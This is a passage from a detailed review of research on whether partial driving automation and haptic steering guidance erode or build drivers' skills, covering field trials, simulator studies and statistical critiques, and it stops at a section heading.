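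Confidence may also vary with the kind of skill. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Autonomous cars require good car drivers* (2018), a summary of the same project, reports that people with little driving practice felt sure of the traffic rules but less sure of difficult situations, such as overtaking a truck. Some of them may have lost the ability to overtake comfortably, while others may never have had it.

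The project also included interviews with three aircraft pilots about working with autopilots, reported in *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling* (Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues, 2017). The interviews can suggest ways to keep skills sharp, but they can't show whether drivers lose them, so the claim about initial skilling rests on the survey. The interviews and the survey result are sometimes presented together as if they supported each other.

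A third part of the project came closer to measuring skill. Two groups practiced taking over from an automated car in a simulator. One group kept practicing for six weeks, and then both took another test. According to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory, the researchers were still analyzing the results in June 2018. The experiment concerned Level 3 cars, so its results would be only indirect evidence about driver assistance.

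### A month in a partly automated Volvo

Field trials record drivers on video instead of relying on their memories. The best known come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first trial, 20 volunteers each had a car for about a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centering.

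IIHS originally reported that Volvo drivers who had grown used to the system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. It then found errors in how its analysts had coded the Volvo video, recoded all of that footage, and dropped the Range Rover group, whose video had not gone through the same checks. The corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers only the ten Volvo drivers. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning, and more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement. These figures can't be compared directly with the original 12, which used manual driving as the baseline instead of the start of the month.

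Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that drivers using cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when they drove manually, and sometimes less. Having to steer may be enough to keep most drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, though few of the drivers used cruise control alone once they were familiar with Pilot Assist.

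A behavior that becomes 17 times as likely can still be rare. The same team followed three more groups of Volvo drivers, with 10, 10 and 9 people. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of time each group spent on various activities on motorways and similar roads, combining manual driving, cruise control and Pilot Assist.

| Share of driving time | Group A | Group B | Group C |
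|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Manipulating a phone | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| All tasks that took the eyes and a hand, including eating and grooming | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |

Even in group C, drivers averaged only about 25 seconds per hour with both hands off the wheel. The analysts counted steering with a knee as steering. One member of group C did this for more than 20 seconds at a time at over 55 mph without lane centering. Distraction was much more common. The 29 drivers were distracted about 30% of the time while Pilot Assist was on, according to CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*.

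Groups A and B were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first two. Group C was highly distracted from the beginning. In the published version of the study, Reagan and colleagues suggest that group C may have adapted faster because its members drove more on roads where the system works well.

That is plausible, but group C differed in other ways too. Its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limitations. Volvo's dealers had also updated the software twice by then. The first update kept the steering assistance working through more curves and past more exits, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The group also had only nine people, so one or two who habitually drove with a phone in their hand could account for much of the 9%.

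### Six to eight weeks of commuting in Utah

Drivers in the IIHS trials chose when to switch the system on, which makes the comparison with manual driving less clear than it seems. People tend to use assistance on easy roads, where they are also most likely to pick up a phone.

In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah had 30 people with no experience of Level 2 systems commute for six to eight weeks, each in one of five models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive manually. The team compared video from that day with video from a day in similar weather when they could use the automation. The people coding the drivers' behavior could not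 see whether the automation was on.

This produced two kinds of manual driving, one that drivers chose and one that the researchers imposed, and the results depended heavily on which one the team compared with automation. Drivers texted more and showed more signs of fatigue, such as yawning and heavy eyelids, with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Neither difference was significant in comparison with the days when they had to drive manually. Only listening to the radio was more common with automation on than in both kinds of manual driving.

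Driving conditions are the likely explanation. Drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, and they probably put their phones away for the same reason. Without the compulsory manual days, some of the texting that people do on any easy stretch of road would have looked like an effect of the automation.

Automation may not explain all of the increase over time. The Utah drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving as the weeks went by, but the increase did not depend significantly on whether the automation was on. They texted unusually little in the first week, perhaps because they were in an unfamiliar car with a camera filming them. The IIHS drivers may also have relaxed as they got used to being in the study.

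The system must still account for most of the increase IIHS found in drivers taking both hands off the wheel, because they can hardly do that for long in a car that isn't steering itself. The Utah cars also gave more warnings per minute as the weeks passed. Most models warned drivers who applied too little force to the wheel, and the Cadillac warned drivers who looked away from the road. In surveys, the drivers said they had grown more comfortable letting their minds wander. The Utah result is a reason to doubt how much extra phone use the automation causes, but a study of 30 drivers can't rule out a moderate increase.

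### What the videos can say about skill

Most of these measurements are of drivers' attention while the system is on, not their manual skill. A driver who watches the road may still have lost some of that skill, and the video would not show it.

The trials help show how much practice people give up. The Utah drivers had automation on for more than 70% of their coded motorway driving, so they lost most of their steering practice on those roads.

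The loss of practice at reading traffic is harder to estimate. If Casner and colleagues are right that pilots keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer flies, a driver who looks at a phone 10% of the time loses at least that share of the practice. The loss could be larger, since a camera can't record what a driver is thinking about. But a driver who looks at a phone just as much when driving manually would lose that practice anyway.

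### The nearest thing to a before-and-after test

The Utah project also tested its drivers on the road before and after the weeks of commuting. Each person drove a straight, busy interstate (I-15) and a winding mountain one (I-80), each once manually and once with automation. The researchers measured workload with a buzzer-and-button task like Miller's, in which slower responses mean a higher workload.

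| Average response time | Before | After 6 to 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, I-15 | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Manual, I-80 | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Automation on, I-15 | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Automation on, I-80 | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Weeks of assistance did not seem to make manual driving harder. In the later manual drives, the drivers responded to the buzzes slightly faster on one road and about as fast as before on the other. They also missed slightly fewer buzzes, and recordings of their brain activity showed no significant change in workload or visual engagement.

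Response times changed most with automation on. On I-15, automation initially slowed responses by 45 milliseconds compared with manual driving, and later by only 20. Strayer and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers gave extra attention to supervising the system at first and less later. On the mountain road, the difference hardly shrank.

The manual-driving results are mildly reassuring, but they don't test skill, because people could weave more without finding the drive more demanding. The drivers had also done the button task before, and that practice could have hidden a small increase in workload. Every participant had automation, so there was no control group commuting manually for the same six to eight weeks to show how large the practice effect was.

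### Why long-term comparisons are difficult

Researchers could instead compare people who have used lane centering for five years with people who have never used it, testing both groups in the same car without driver assistance. But the groups would have differed before the first group started using the system. People with newer cars tend to have more money. Some choose assistance because they dislike driving or have noticed their abilities declining with age, so they might do worse on the test even if the system had no effect. Others choose it because they are enthusiastic about cars, which would bias the result the other way.

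A less obvious problem is that people who use lane centering may drive farther than people who don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anna drives 30,000 km a year and uses lane centering for 60% of it, so she still steers for 12,000 km. Ben drives 8,000 km a year without lane centering. Anna gets 50% more manual practice than Ben, so if she steers better, that doesn't show that lane centering is harmless.

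A study should compare Anna with someone who drives 30,000 km a year entirely by hand, since she would have driven roughly that much by hand without the system. Comparing her with someone who drives 12,000 km by hand would leave out the lost practice that the study is supposed to measure. Even equal distances may not give equal practice, because her assisted kilometers are probably the easy ones, and an hour on narrow streets may teach or maintain more skill than an hour on an empty motorway.

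Sorting people into users and non-users also hides how much use varies. In the Utah study, individual drivers had automation on between 25% and 99% of the time, even though all of them had agreed to commute on motorways and were encouraged to use it.

Pilots are easier to study in this respect because airlines keep records of their flights. Most drivers have no such records, although a car could easily log how far its driver has steered by hand. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann that linked automation to eroded fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots.

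Following the same drivers for years would avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Over five years people age, move house and change cars. The system changes too, as it did twice during the Volvo trial, which lasted about two and a half years.

Insurance claims can't settle the question either. In 2020, IIHS noted that claims data showed no clear safety benefit from lane centering beyond that of adaptive cruise control. The steering assistance may prevent few crashes, drivers may pay less attention while it is on, or they may drive worse when it is off, and these possibilities can't be separated using only the total number of claims.

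In the most convincing study, researchers would lend people identical cars, disable lane centering in a randomly chosen half, log every kilometer, and test everyone's unassisted driving at the start and after a year. The Utah team's results suggest that drivers would mostly comply even if researchers only asked them to leave the system off. Automation appeared in only 26 of the 317 recordings from days when drivers were not supposed to use it.

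Such a study would have to be large, because any loss of steering skill would probably be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or about 200 if scores on the first test predicted scores on the second fairly well (a correlation of 0.7). The field trials cited here had 9 to 30 people per group.

It would be cheaper to start with parking, because a year of use could produce a much larger effect. If the difference were 0.8 standard deviations, about 25 people per group would be enough. The test would need only a plain car and a marked space.

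## Does guidance through the steering wheel teach people to steer?

Guidance through the steering wheel can help people learn to steer, at least in a simulator, if it weakens as they improve. Strong, constant guidance has worked no better than practice without guidance, and in some simpler tasks it has worked worse. Unlike most studies of everyday use, the main experiments on this question tested people without assistance before and after they trained with it. But the groups were small, and most of the tests came soon after the last assisted run.

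### How the guidance works

A guidance system first needs a path. In a simulator, a computer knows where the road or parking space is, so it can calculate a path and the wheel angle that would keep the car on it. A motor on the steering column then pushes the wheel toward that angle. In the simplest version, the motor acts like a spring:

τ = −K(θ − θ_d)

Here τ is the motor's torque, θ is the actual wheel angle, θ_d is the desired angle and K is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose K is 0.1 newton-meters per degree and the driver has turned the wheel 10 degrees too far to the left. The motor then applies 1 newton-meter of torque to the right, which a driver can easily overpower. A stiffer spring pushes harder for the same error. If it is stiff enough, the car follows the path even when the driver lets go, and the guidance amounts to lane centering.

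In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), de Winter and Dodou reviewed the effects of guidance through the steering wheel. While the guidance was on, drivers in simulators followed a path more accurately and had more attention to spare for other tasks. In one experiment they also had more collisions, because the guidance did not steer them around objects in the middle of the path. De Winter and Dodou were more interested in what happens when the guidance stops, which few driving studies had examined.

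### The guidance hypothesis

Research on how people learn movements gives reason to worry that guidance through the steering wheel may hinder learning. The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter formalized in 1984, predicts that extra feedback improves people's performance while they have it but leaves them performing worse once it stops. This feedback can be a push toward the right movement, a display of the current error or a score after each attempt. The more strongly it guides people, the more it should harm their learning.

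One proposed reason is that learners come to rely on the push and pay less attention to what they can see, such as the angle between the car and the lane. In *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level*, Marchal-Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2009) propose another reason, that the push changes the task. A learner whose wheel resists every excessive turn doesn't find out how the car responds when she turns too far.

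de Winter and Dodou describe a 1994 experiment by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite that fits the hypothesis well. People had to move a lever to a target angle without being able to see it. In some attempts, a block stopped the lever at exactly the right place. One group had the block in 83% of attempts throughout six practice sessions. The other had it in 50% of attempts at first, then 33%, then 16%. Everyone was perfectly accurate when the block was there. Once it was gone, accuracy fell, and it fell further in the group that had relied on the block more. The gap was especially large after a night's sleep and when the target moved to a new position, so it was more than a brief carry-over effect.

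Unlike the people in that experiment, drivers can see the road, so the push on the wheel is not their only source of information, and they can overrule it. The lever results may therefore exaggerate how dependent a driver would become on gentle guidance.

A separate effect can make guidance look worse than it is. When a robot pushes people's hands sideways as they reach for a target, they learn to compensate. If the push stops, their hands veer the other way for a while. Drivers could make a similar error just after the motor guiding the steering wheel switches off, and if they were tested then, it would look as if they had failed to learn.

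### A wheelchair and a vibrating seat

Some of the first evidence against the guidance hypothesis came from a 2008 study in which Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer had young adults steer a simulated wheelchair along a winding line with a motorized steering wheel. People who had practiced with guidance steered slightly better on their own than people who had practiced without it, apparently because they had learned to start their turns earlier. Even guidance of fixed strength helped a little. People whose guidance had adapted to their errors made smaller errors when it ended than people who had fixed guidance, but this difference soon disappeared with more practice.

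Marchal-Crespo and colleagues then tested whether the benefit of adaptive guidance would last a week. Thirty young adults first steered a wheelchair around a 120-meter circuit 15 times without help. The wheelchair moved at a constant speed, so they only had to steer. A week later, after two more unaided runs, one group did another 20 without guidance, while the other did 15 with guidance and five without. Everyone came back after another week for two unaided runs.

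The computer adjusted the firmness of the guidance, G, many times during each run:

G_next = f × G + g × |error|

The factor f is slightly less than 1, so the guidance gradually softens when the learner stays on the line. The second term makes it firmer again when she strays, and g sets how quickly. The help therefore decreases automatically as the learner improves.

A week after training, the guided group had improved more than the unguided group, even though it had done far fewer unaided runs during the training session. But the evidence is thin. The p value was 0.042 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. The study also included older participants, who did not benefit significantly as a group.

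Guidance may be most useful for learning when to act. A wheelchair, like a car, can't change direction instantly, so the driver has to begin turning before the bend. *Haptic guidance for enhancing human motor learning*, a 2009 dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, describes a pinball-like game that depended entirely on timing. Guidance that removed every error did not help people learn the game, but guidance in proportion to their errors helped the less skilled players. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that guidance through a joystick helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair.

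Guidance seems less useful when timing matters less. *Haptic assistance impairs learning* reports that people learned to trace a line on a computer screen less well when a motorized stylus guided them. Tracing depends mostly on where the hand goes, while steering into a bend depends heavily on when the turn begins. That may be why the results differ, but the studies also used different devices and different kinds of help.

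Another approach is to give no feedback until the driver makes a sizable error. de Winter and Dodou cite a 2011 simulator experiment by de Groot and colleagues, in which people without a driver's license practiced keeping a car in the center of its lane. For one group, the seat vibrated when the car was more than half a meter from the center, and for another, when it was within half a meter. The first group did better both during practice and afterward. But its advantage over learners who had practiced without the off-center vibrations shrank once the vibrations stopped.

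A vibrating seat doesn't move the steering wheel, so this is only indirect evidence about guidance torque. Still, de Winter and Dodou concluded that systems should warn or assist drivers only when they go outside acceptable limits. Drivers then practice normally while they stay within the limits, and get less help as they improve.

### Parking a model car

Researchers have also tried guidance for parking. In an early attempt, *Effect of Haptic Assistance on Learning Vehicle Reverse Parking Skills* (2014), Hirokawa, Uesugi and colleagues used a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale. Participants sat in a separate driving seat, where screens in place of windows and mirrors showed the view from a camera on the car. They drove forward, stopped wherever they chose and then reversed into a space between two cones.

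Ten people who had been driving for 12 to 30 years each made 15 parking attempts. One group had no help, while the other had guidance torque only in attempts 6 to 10. The torque grew with the error in the steering angle but stayed weak enough for the driver to override. The analysis excluded one person who had taken part in preliminary tests and another who could already park much better than the rest.

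| Successful attempts | No assistance | Assistance in attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts 1–5 | 10% | 10% |
| Attempts 11–15 | 53% | 65% |
| Attempts 11–15, from a good starting point | 69% | 71% |
| Attempts 11–15, from a poor starting point | 17% | 50% |

Most of the improvement happened without any guidance, since the unassisted group's success rate also rose from 10% to 53%. These were experienced drivers, so much of what they learned was probably how to handle the model car. The groups differed most in attempts where the driver had to recover from a poor starting position, but each group made only about half a dozen of those.

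Hirokawa and colleagues also combined position, angle and speed into a parking score. The assisted group scored significantly higher in the last five attempts, with a reported p value below 0.01. But with eight drivers remaining, the test they used could not give a p value below about 0.02 if it compared one score per driver, no matter how the drivers were divided into groups. They must have counted attempts separately, which overstates the evidence because attempts by the same driver tend to be alike. Still, the study made the right comparison by testing assisted drivers directly against unassisted ones.

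### Wada's parking experiment

Wada tested his own proposal for guidance with 18 people, who reversed into a parking space in a stationary simulator. They were 19 to 23 years old and had licenses, but drove less than once a month. A 250-watt motor turned the steering wheel according to this rule:

τ = −C × |e| × (θ − θ_d)

As before, θ is the actual wheel angle and θ_d is the desired one. The new term, e, is the distance between the car and the ideal path, the shortest smooth curve the car could physically follow into the space. C sets the overall strength.

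Because the rule multiplies the two errors, the torque fades quickly as the driver gets better. If she halves both her distance from the path and her error in the wheel angle, the torque falls to a quarter. If the car is exactly on the path, the motor applies no torque even when the wheel is at the wrong angle. She can therefore make a steering mistake and see the car begin to drift before the motor corrects her.

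Six people received no torque (C = 0), six received weak torque (C = 0.5) and six received strong torque (C = 1.0). After some practice, each person made 26 attempts. In some attempts they drove forward and chose where to start reversing, and in others they started reversing from a fixed point.

| Attempts | Torque in the two assisted groups | Where the driver started reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Off | Driver's choice |
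| 11–20 | On | Fixed point |
| 21–23 | Off | Fixed point |
| 24–26 | Off | Driver's choice |

Wada measured how far the car strayed from the ideal path, then compared each later set of attempts with the first ten. These are the p values for the reductions in error:

| Compared with attempts 1–10 | No torque | Weak torque | Strong torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts 11–20 | Not significant | 0.003 | 0.001 |
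| Attempts 21–23 | Not significant | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Attempts 24–26 | Not significant | Not significant | 0.048 |

Both assisted groups did better while the motor was helping and kept some of the improvement in the next three attempts. They also applied less torque to the wheel themselves, both during and after the assistance, which Wada took as a sign of lower workload. He concluded that assistance can make a task easier and improve skill at the same time, and that stronger torque from the motor worked better. The results are compatible with his conclusions but support them less strongly than they appear to in the table.

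One problem is that attempts 21 to 23 began from a fixed point, while the first ten began wherever the driver had stopped. A good starting point makes parking easier, and the group without torque tended to do better from the fixed point than in its last three attempts (p = 0.070). So part of the apparent learning in attempts 21 to 23 may come from the easier start. The fair comparison is between the first ten attempts and the last three, when drivers again chose where to start. In that comparison, only the strong-torque group improved significantly, and its result was only just significant.

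The table also compares each group with itself across the four sets of attempts. The change in the group without torque was close to significant (p = 0.057), so that group may have been improving too. A significant improvement in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the first group improved more. That would require comparing the groups' improvements from attempts 1–10 to attempts 24–26, and Wada reports no such test.

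He did find that the groups followed different patterns over all four sets of attempts (p = 0.029). But those sets include attempts 11 to 20, when a motor helped two of the groups steer. That help could have produced the different patterns even if nobody learned anything from it.

The reported test of whether the groups differed overall also contains an error. Both the preprint and the published paper give an F value of 2.081 and a p value of 0.081. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within each group. For three groups and 18 people, an F of 2.081 corresponds to a p value of about 0.16. An F of 2.981 would give 0.081, so one digit was most likely mistyped. The difference is not statistically significant with either value.

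With six people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. Wada's experiment could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit, and one or two fast learners in the strong-torque group could have produced much of the benefit it found.

Among the 12 people guided by steering torque, those whose error fell most with assistance also tended to keep the largest improvements afterward (a correlation of 0.73). Wada suggests that doing much better with assistance promotes learning. But he calculated both improvements from the same starting score, so anyone who did badly in the first ten attempts had more room to improve on both measures. Even if the scores before, during and after assistance were unrelated and equally spread out, this method would produce a correlation of about 0.5. With 12 people, 0.73 is not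 clearly different from that.

Finally, the neighboring cars and the participant's initial position were the same in all 26 parking attempts, so people could have memorized when to turn the wheel without learning to judge a different space. Wada acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether the skill carries over to other settings. The pooled results for "training wheels" methods are a reason for caution.

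### Teaching people to race

*Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested fading directly in a larger experiment at the University of Michigan, which used guidance to teach people to steer a simulated race car. Racing is a good test of teaching because even people who can drive have plenty to learn. A fast driver approaches a hairpin from the outside of the track, turns in at the right moment and cuts close to the inside of the bend. Few people know when to turn in without practice.

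The 48 participants were 23 years old on average, and 37 of them had driven a race car or go-kart before. They steered around a flat version of Thunderhill West, a track in California, while a computer controlled the speed, up to 27.5 meters per second (99 km/h). Each person did eight test runs without steering assistance, then 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more test runs without assistance.

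Shen and colleagues assigned people at random to one of three kinds of training. One group practiced without assistance. Another had full assistance in every run, and a third had assistance that faded. An assistance level from 0 to 100 controlled the forces on the wheel:

- At 100, the motor steers and also tries to cancel any torque from the driver's hands.
- From 100 to 60, the motor gradually stops cancelling the driver's torque. It can still drive a good lap by itself if the driver doesn't interfere.
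- From 60 to 35, the guidance weakens, and the driver has to contribute more to get a good lap.
- From 35 to 0, the guidance is too weak to get the car around reliably. It disappears as the normal feel of the road returns.

Drivers with full assistance kept their hands on the wheel for 25 runs, but the system was designed to give them no influence over the car. Full assistance was therefore much stronger than the guidance in the parking experiments.

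### How the assistance faded

After each run, participants got a score from 0 to 100. The computer combined lap time (70%) with how well they stayed on the track (30%), then multiplied the result by the share of the lap they completed, so a driver who spun out halfway could score 50 at most.

In the fading group, the score S also determined how much help the driver would get next. The passing score was 90. The first step was to calculate a change in the assistance level:

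change = 0.8 × (90 − S) if S is below 90

change = 1.5 × (90 − S) if S is 90 or above

The computer limited the change in assistance level to between −15 and +25 points. A driver's score of 70 would raise the level by 16 points, and a score of 96 would lower it by 9.

The computer then combined the adjusted level with a planned level for that stage of training:

planned level after run k = 50 × [1 + tanh(−0.165 × (k − 12))]

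This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100, passes through 50 after run 12 and ends near zero. It had upper and lower limits around it. After run 12, the next assistance level had to be between about 35 and 71, whatever the driver's score. After run 20, it could not exceed about 13. The last two runs had no assistance.

So the assistance faded on a timetable that left some room for individual progress, a mixture of the adaptive and fixed schedules in the pooled training research. Shen and colleagues had no group whose assistance faded on a fixed schedule, so their experiment can't show how much the individual adjustments contributed.

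### What the race drivers learned

| Tests without steering assistance | Trained with no assistance | Trained with full assistance | Trained with fading assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 43.5 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| Average score after training | 68.0 | 63.4 | 86.8 |
| Standard deviation of drivers' average scores after training | 21.7 | 22.7 | 7.5 |
| Average time for a completed lap after training | 112.2 s | 111.9 s | 108.8 s |
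| Area between the car's path and the track edge when it ran wide, after training | 64 m² | 111 m² | 19 m² |

The fading group ended with significantly higher scores than the other two groups and completed every lap in the final tests. It had also started with the highest average score. The starting differences were not statistically significant, but they account for about 6 points of the final 19-point gap between the fading group and the group with no assistance. The fading group improved by about 37 points, and the other two by about 24 each.

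This is good evidence that fading guidance can work better than unassisted practice, at least in the short term. The unassisted group did worse even though all 25 of its training runs matched the test conditions, which should have been an advantage. Something in the fading group's training must have made up for having less unassisted practice.

Before the hairpins, drivers in the fading group consistently moved toward the outside of the track and turned in at similar points. In the other groups, the points where drivers turned in and came out of the bend varied much more. Guidance seems to have shown people a line that they might have taken many more laps to find on their own. This fits the wheelchair experiments, in which guided learners also improved the timing of their turns.

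The full-assistance group felt the correct line for 25 laps but did not learn to reproduce it consistently. These drivers didn't have to decide when to turn, and they got no practice correcting their own mistakes. The fading group had to take over both tasks gradually.

The groups also received different instructions. Shen and colleagues told the fading group to be careful about intervening when assistance was high, to adapt as it weakened and to take the lead when it was low. Before each run, these drivers saw how much help to expect. Some of their advantage may have come from the advice, which could have helped even without guidance through the wheel.

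### Did full assistance do any harm?

Full assistance did not erode skill in this experiment. Drivers who had it throughout training scored 24 points higher afterward than before. They finished about 5 points behind those who practiced without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is surprising if drivers learn only by steering, because the full-assistance group had almost no steering practice during training.

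Both groups probably made much of their improvement during the first eight test runs, so the full-assistance drivers may have learned most of what they knew before the motor helped them. The group without assistance averaged 43.5 over those runs but was scoring about 60 when training began, and it improved to only about 70 over the next 25 laps. Practice without assistance was therefore not very effective, and matching it was not much of an achievement.

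The comparison is also imprecise. With 16 drivers in each group and such widely scattered scores, the true difference could be anything from about 11 points in favor of full assistance to about 21 points against it. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out the possibility that drivers learned considerably less with full assistance.

The full-assistance group also ran wide the most in completed laps, though not significantly more than the group without assistance. Shen and colleagues think that suddenly losing full assistance left drivers confused and hesitant, so they turned too late. If so, this carry-over effect may have made their skill look worse than it was, and a test a week later could have shown whether they caught up.

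Such a test would matter even more for the fading group. Shen and colleagues call its results promising for long-term learning, but ten minutes is too short to show that people will keep a skill. In the wheelchair experiment, the benefit remained after a week, though the evidence was weak.

Lane centering in an ordinary car is more like full assistance than fading assistance, because its help doesn't decrease as the driver improves. But the driver can overrule it, and normally has no reason to learn a special line down the lane. The racing results therefore don't imply that lane centering will teach people to steer, or that fading it would make an experienced driver better at keeping to a straight motorway lane.

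The race drivers also never chose their speed, because the computer worked the accelerator and brakes in every run, including the tests before and after training. Someone who had learned where to turn into a hairpin would still have to learn when to brake for it.

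## Does automating some controls teach people the others?

Automating some controls can help beginners, at least for the rest of the day. In one simulator experiment, people learned to drive a race track faster and more cleanly after a computer mostly handled two controls and left them the third. That system chose the third control to suit each learner, whereas adaptive cruise control always leaves the driver the steering. No study seems to have tested whether people steer better without adaptive cruise control after practicing with it.

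### Does automating one control free attention?

Part-task training can help an overloaded learner only if removing one task frees her attention for the others. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) measured spare attention in two simulator experiments, mostly with students at the University of Southampton. Each person drove through a town four times, with a different level of automation each time. About every three minutes, the driver had to deal with an event such as a pedestrian walking into the road.

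A diamond appeared on each side of the view ahead. Occasionally one turned into a triangle, and the driver had to press a matching button. The researchers told drivers to respond only if it didn't affect their driving, so a fast response suggested that they had attention to spare.

In the first experiment, with 24 people, two of the four levels of automation worked only at junctions, about a fifth of the route. Ten people remarked that they hadn't noticed one of these systems, which took over the steering. The second experiment, with 27 people, is a better test of fractionation because each system worked for nearly the whole drive. People drove manually, with automated speed, with automated steering, and with both. They responded to the triangles faster with either system than in manual driving, and fastest with both. Their response times didn't differ significantly between automated speed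 and automated steering.

The comparison with manual driving is flawed because the manual drives used a manual gearbox and the others an automatic. Some of the extra attention may have come from not having to change gear. Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham found that novices in manual cars noticed fewer road signs downtown than novices in automatics, while experienced drivers did equally well in both. But the gearbox can't explain why people were faster with both systems than with one. Steering and speed control each seem to take some attention that a driver could use for something else.

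Twelve of the 27 people said that automated speed control made them feel stressed or uneasy, and six weren't sure that it would brake. A learner who is wondering whether the car will stop has less attention for steering. Automated steering was more popular, and 11 people called it the easiest or their preferred way to drive.

The reduction in mental workload is less certain on real roads. The Utah commuters responded more slowly to a buzzer with partial automation on than when they drove manually, especially before they were used to it. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant drop in mental workload at Level 2. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for people with experience of automation, or on long drives.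 If so, a new driver, who most needs the help, would benefit least in an unfamiliar car.

Too little work can also be a problem. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) warns that it degrades an operator's attention, leaving less capacity for anything unusual. Miller used this theory to explain why drivers weaved more after using lane centering, but it fitted that experiment poorly. Underload is also less of a concern for a beginner who still has a difficult control to work.

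### Do drivers handle the remaining control better?

People sometimes do better at the controls left to them while the assistance is on. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulator experiment in which twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and hit targets. It reports that their manual tracking was more accurate when a computer took over some or all of the targeting.

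A similar hint comes from braking in de Winter and colleagues' second experiment, in which a stop sign sometimes appeared on the screen. People took an average of 0.79 seconds to brake with automated steering, 0.93 in manual driving and 1.00 with automated speed. Only the difference between automated steering and automated speed was clearly significant. De Winter and colleagues suggest that people with automated steering kept their feet near the pedals and no longer had to think about the wheel.

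The car ahead also braked hard once in each drive. Five people hit it, all while the system controlled their speed and they steered. The system followed at about 23 meters, compared with an average of 40 meters in manual driving, so they had less room to stop. But nobody crashed when the system also steered, even though the gap was only 21 meters. Automating the steering as well seems to have made people readier to brake.

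Evidence that cruise control improves steering is weaker. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive a simulated route through a small town and around a three-lane highway six times, using cruise control whenever they liked. Averaged over the six drives, the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP), which measures how much a car weaves in its lane, was about 55 cm with cruise control on and 70 cm with it off. But people said they used it on the highway and avoided it in town, so the two figures come partly from different roads.

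Two of the study's other results are hard to explain if cruise control steadied people's steering by freeing their attention. Cruise control made the least difference in the drives with roadworks and heavy traffic, where having less to do should help a driver most. People also weaved less when they had to do sums such as 83 + 42 aloud. If spare attention made steering steadier, the sums should have made people weave more.

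In the Federal Highway Administration's experiment, the researchers assigned the systems, so the drivers' own choices can't explain the results. Drivers with cruise control looked at the road more, but only the two groups with lane keeping tended to stay closer to the center of the lane (p = 0.081). Lane keeping didn't help people hold a steadier speed either. However, the lane keeping system left drivers nearly all of the steering, so it can't have freed much attention. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

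Miller's study is a better test of whether automated steering teaches people to use the pedals, because it included manual drives afterward. The drivers who had used lane centering ended up with a smaller safety margin behind the car ahead. But nobody was trying to teach them anything, and they had spent much of their spare attention on a touchscreen.

### Leaving the learner one control

In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) did try to teach people, using a system called Z-COACH. They used a simulated version of Thunderhill West, the same race track as in the Michigan steering study. Of the 50 participants, 92% were university students, and none had driven on a race track before.

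Z-COACH uses blended shared control, in which software combines the learner's input with a computer's:

input to the car = α × computer's input + (1 − α) × learner's input

The number α is the computer's share of the steering. Suppose α is 0.8. If the learner turns the wheel 30 degrees to the right and the computer steers 10 degrees the same way, the car steers as if someone had turned the wheel 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 degrees to the right.

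Unlike haptic guidance, this kind of blending doesn't let the learner feel the correction. The car takes the bend well, so she may conclude that 30 degrees was right.

Z-COACH avoids this problem for one control at a time. During coaching, α is 0.8 for two of the three controls (steering, throttle and brake) and zero for the third. A learner who is practicing steering alone controls the wheel, so any steering mistake is clearly her own. She still works the pedals, but the computer supplies 80% of what reaches the throttle and brakes.

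This is a milder form of fractionation than cruise control because the learner still uses all three controls, though mistakes with only one of them have their full effect. The computer also bases its driving on laps by an experienced member of a racing club, so it slows down for bends. This lets her practice steering at roughly the speeds a good driver would choose, rather than at the fixed speed of ordinary cruise control.

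### How Z-COACH chooses the control

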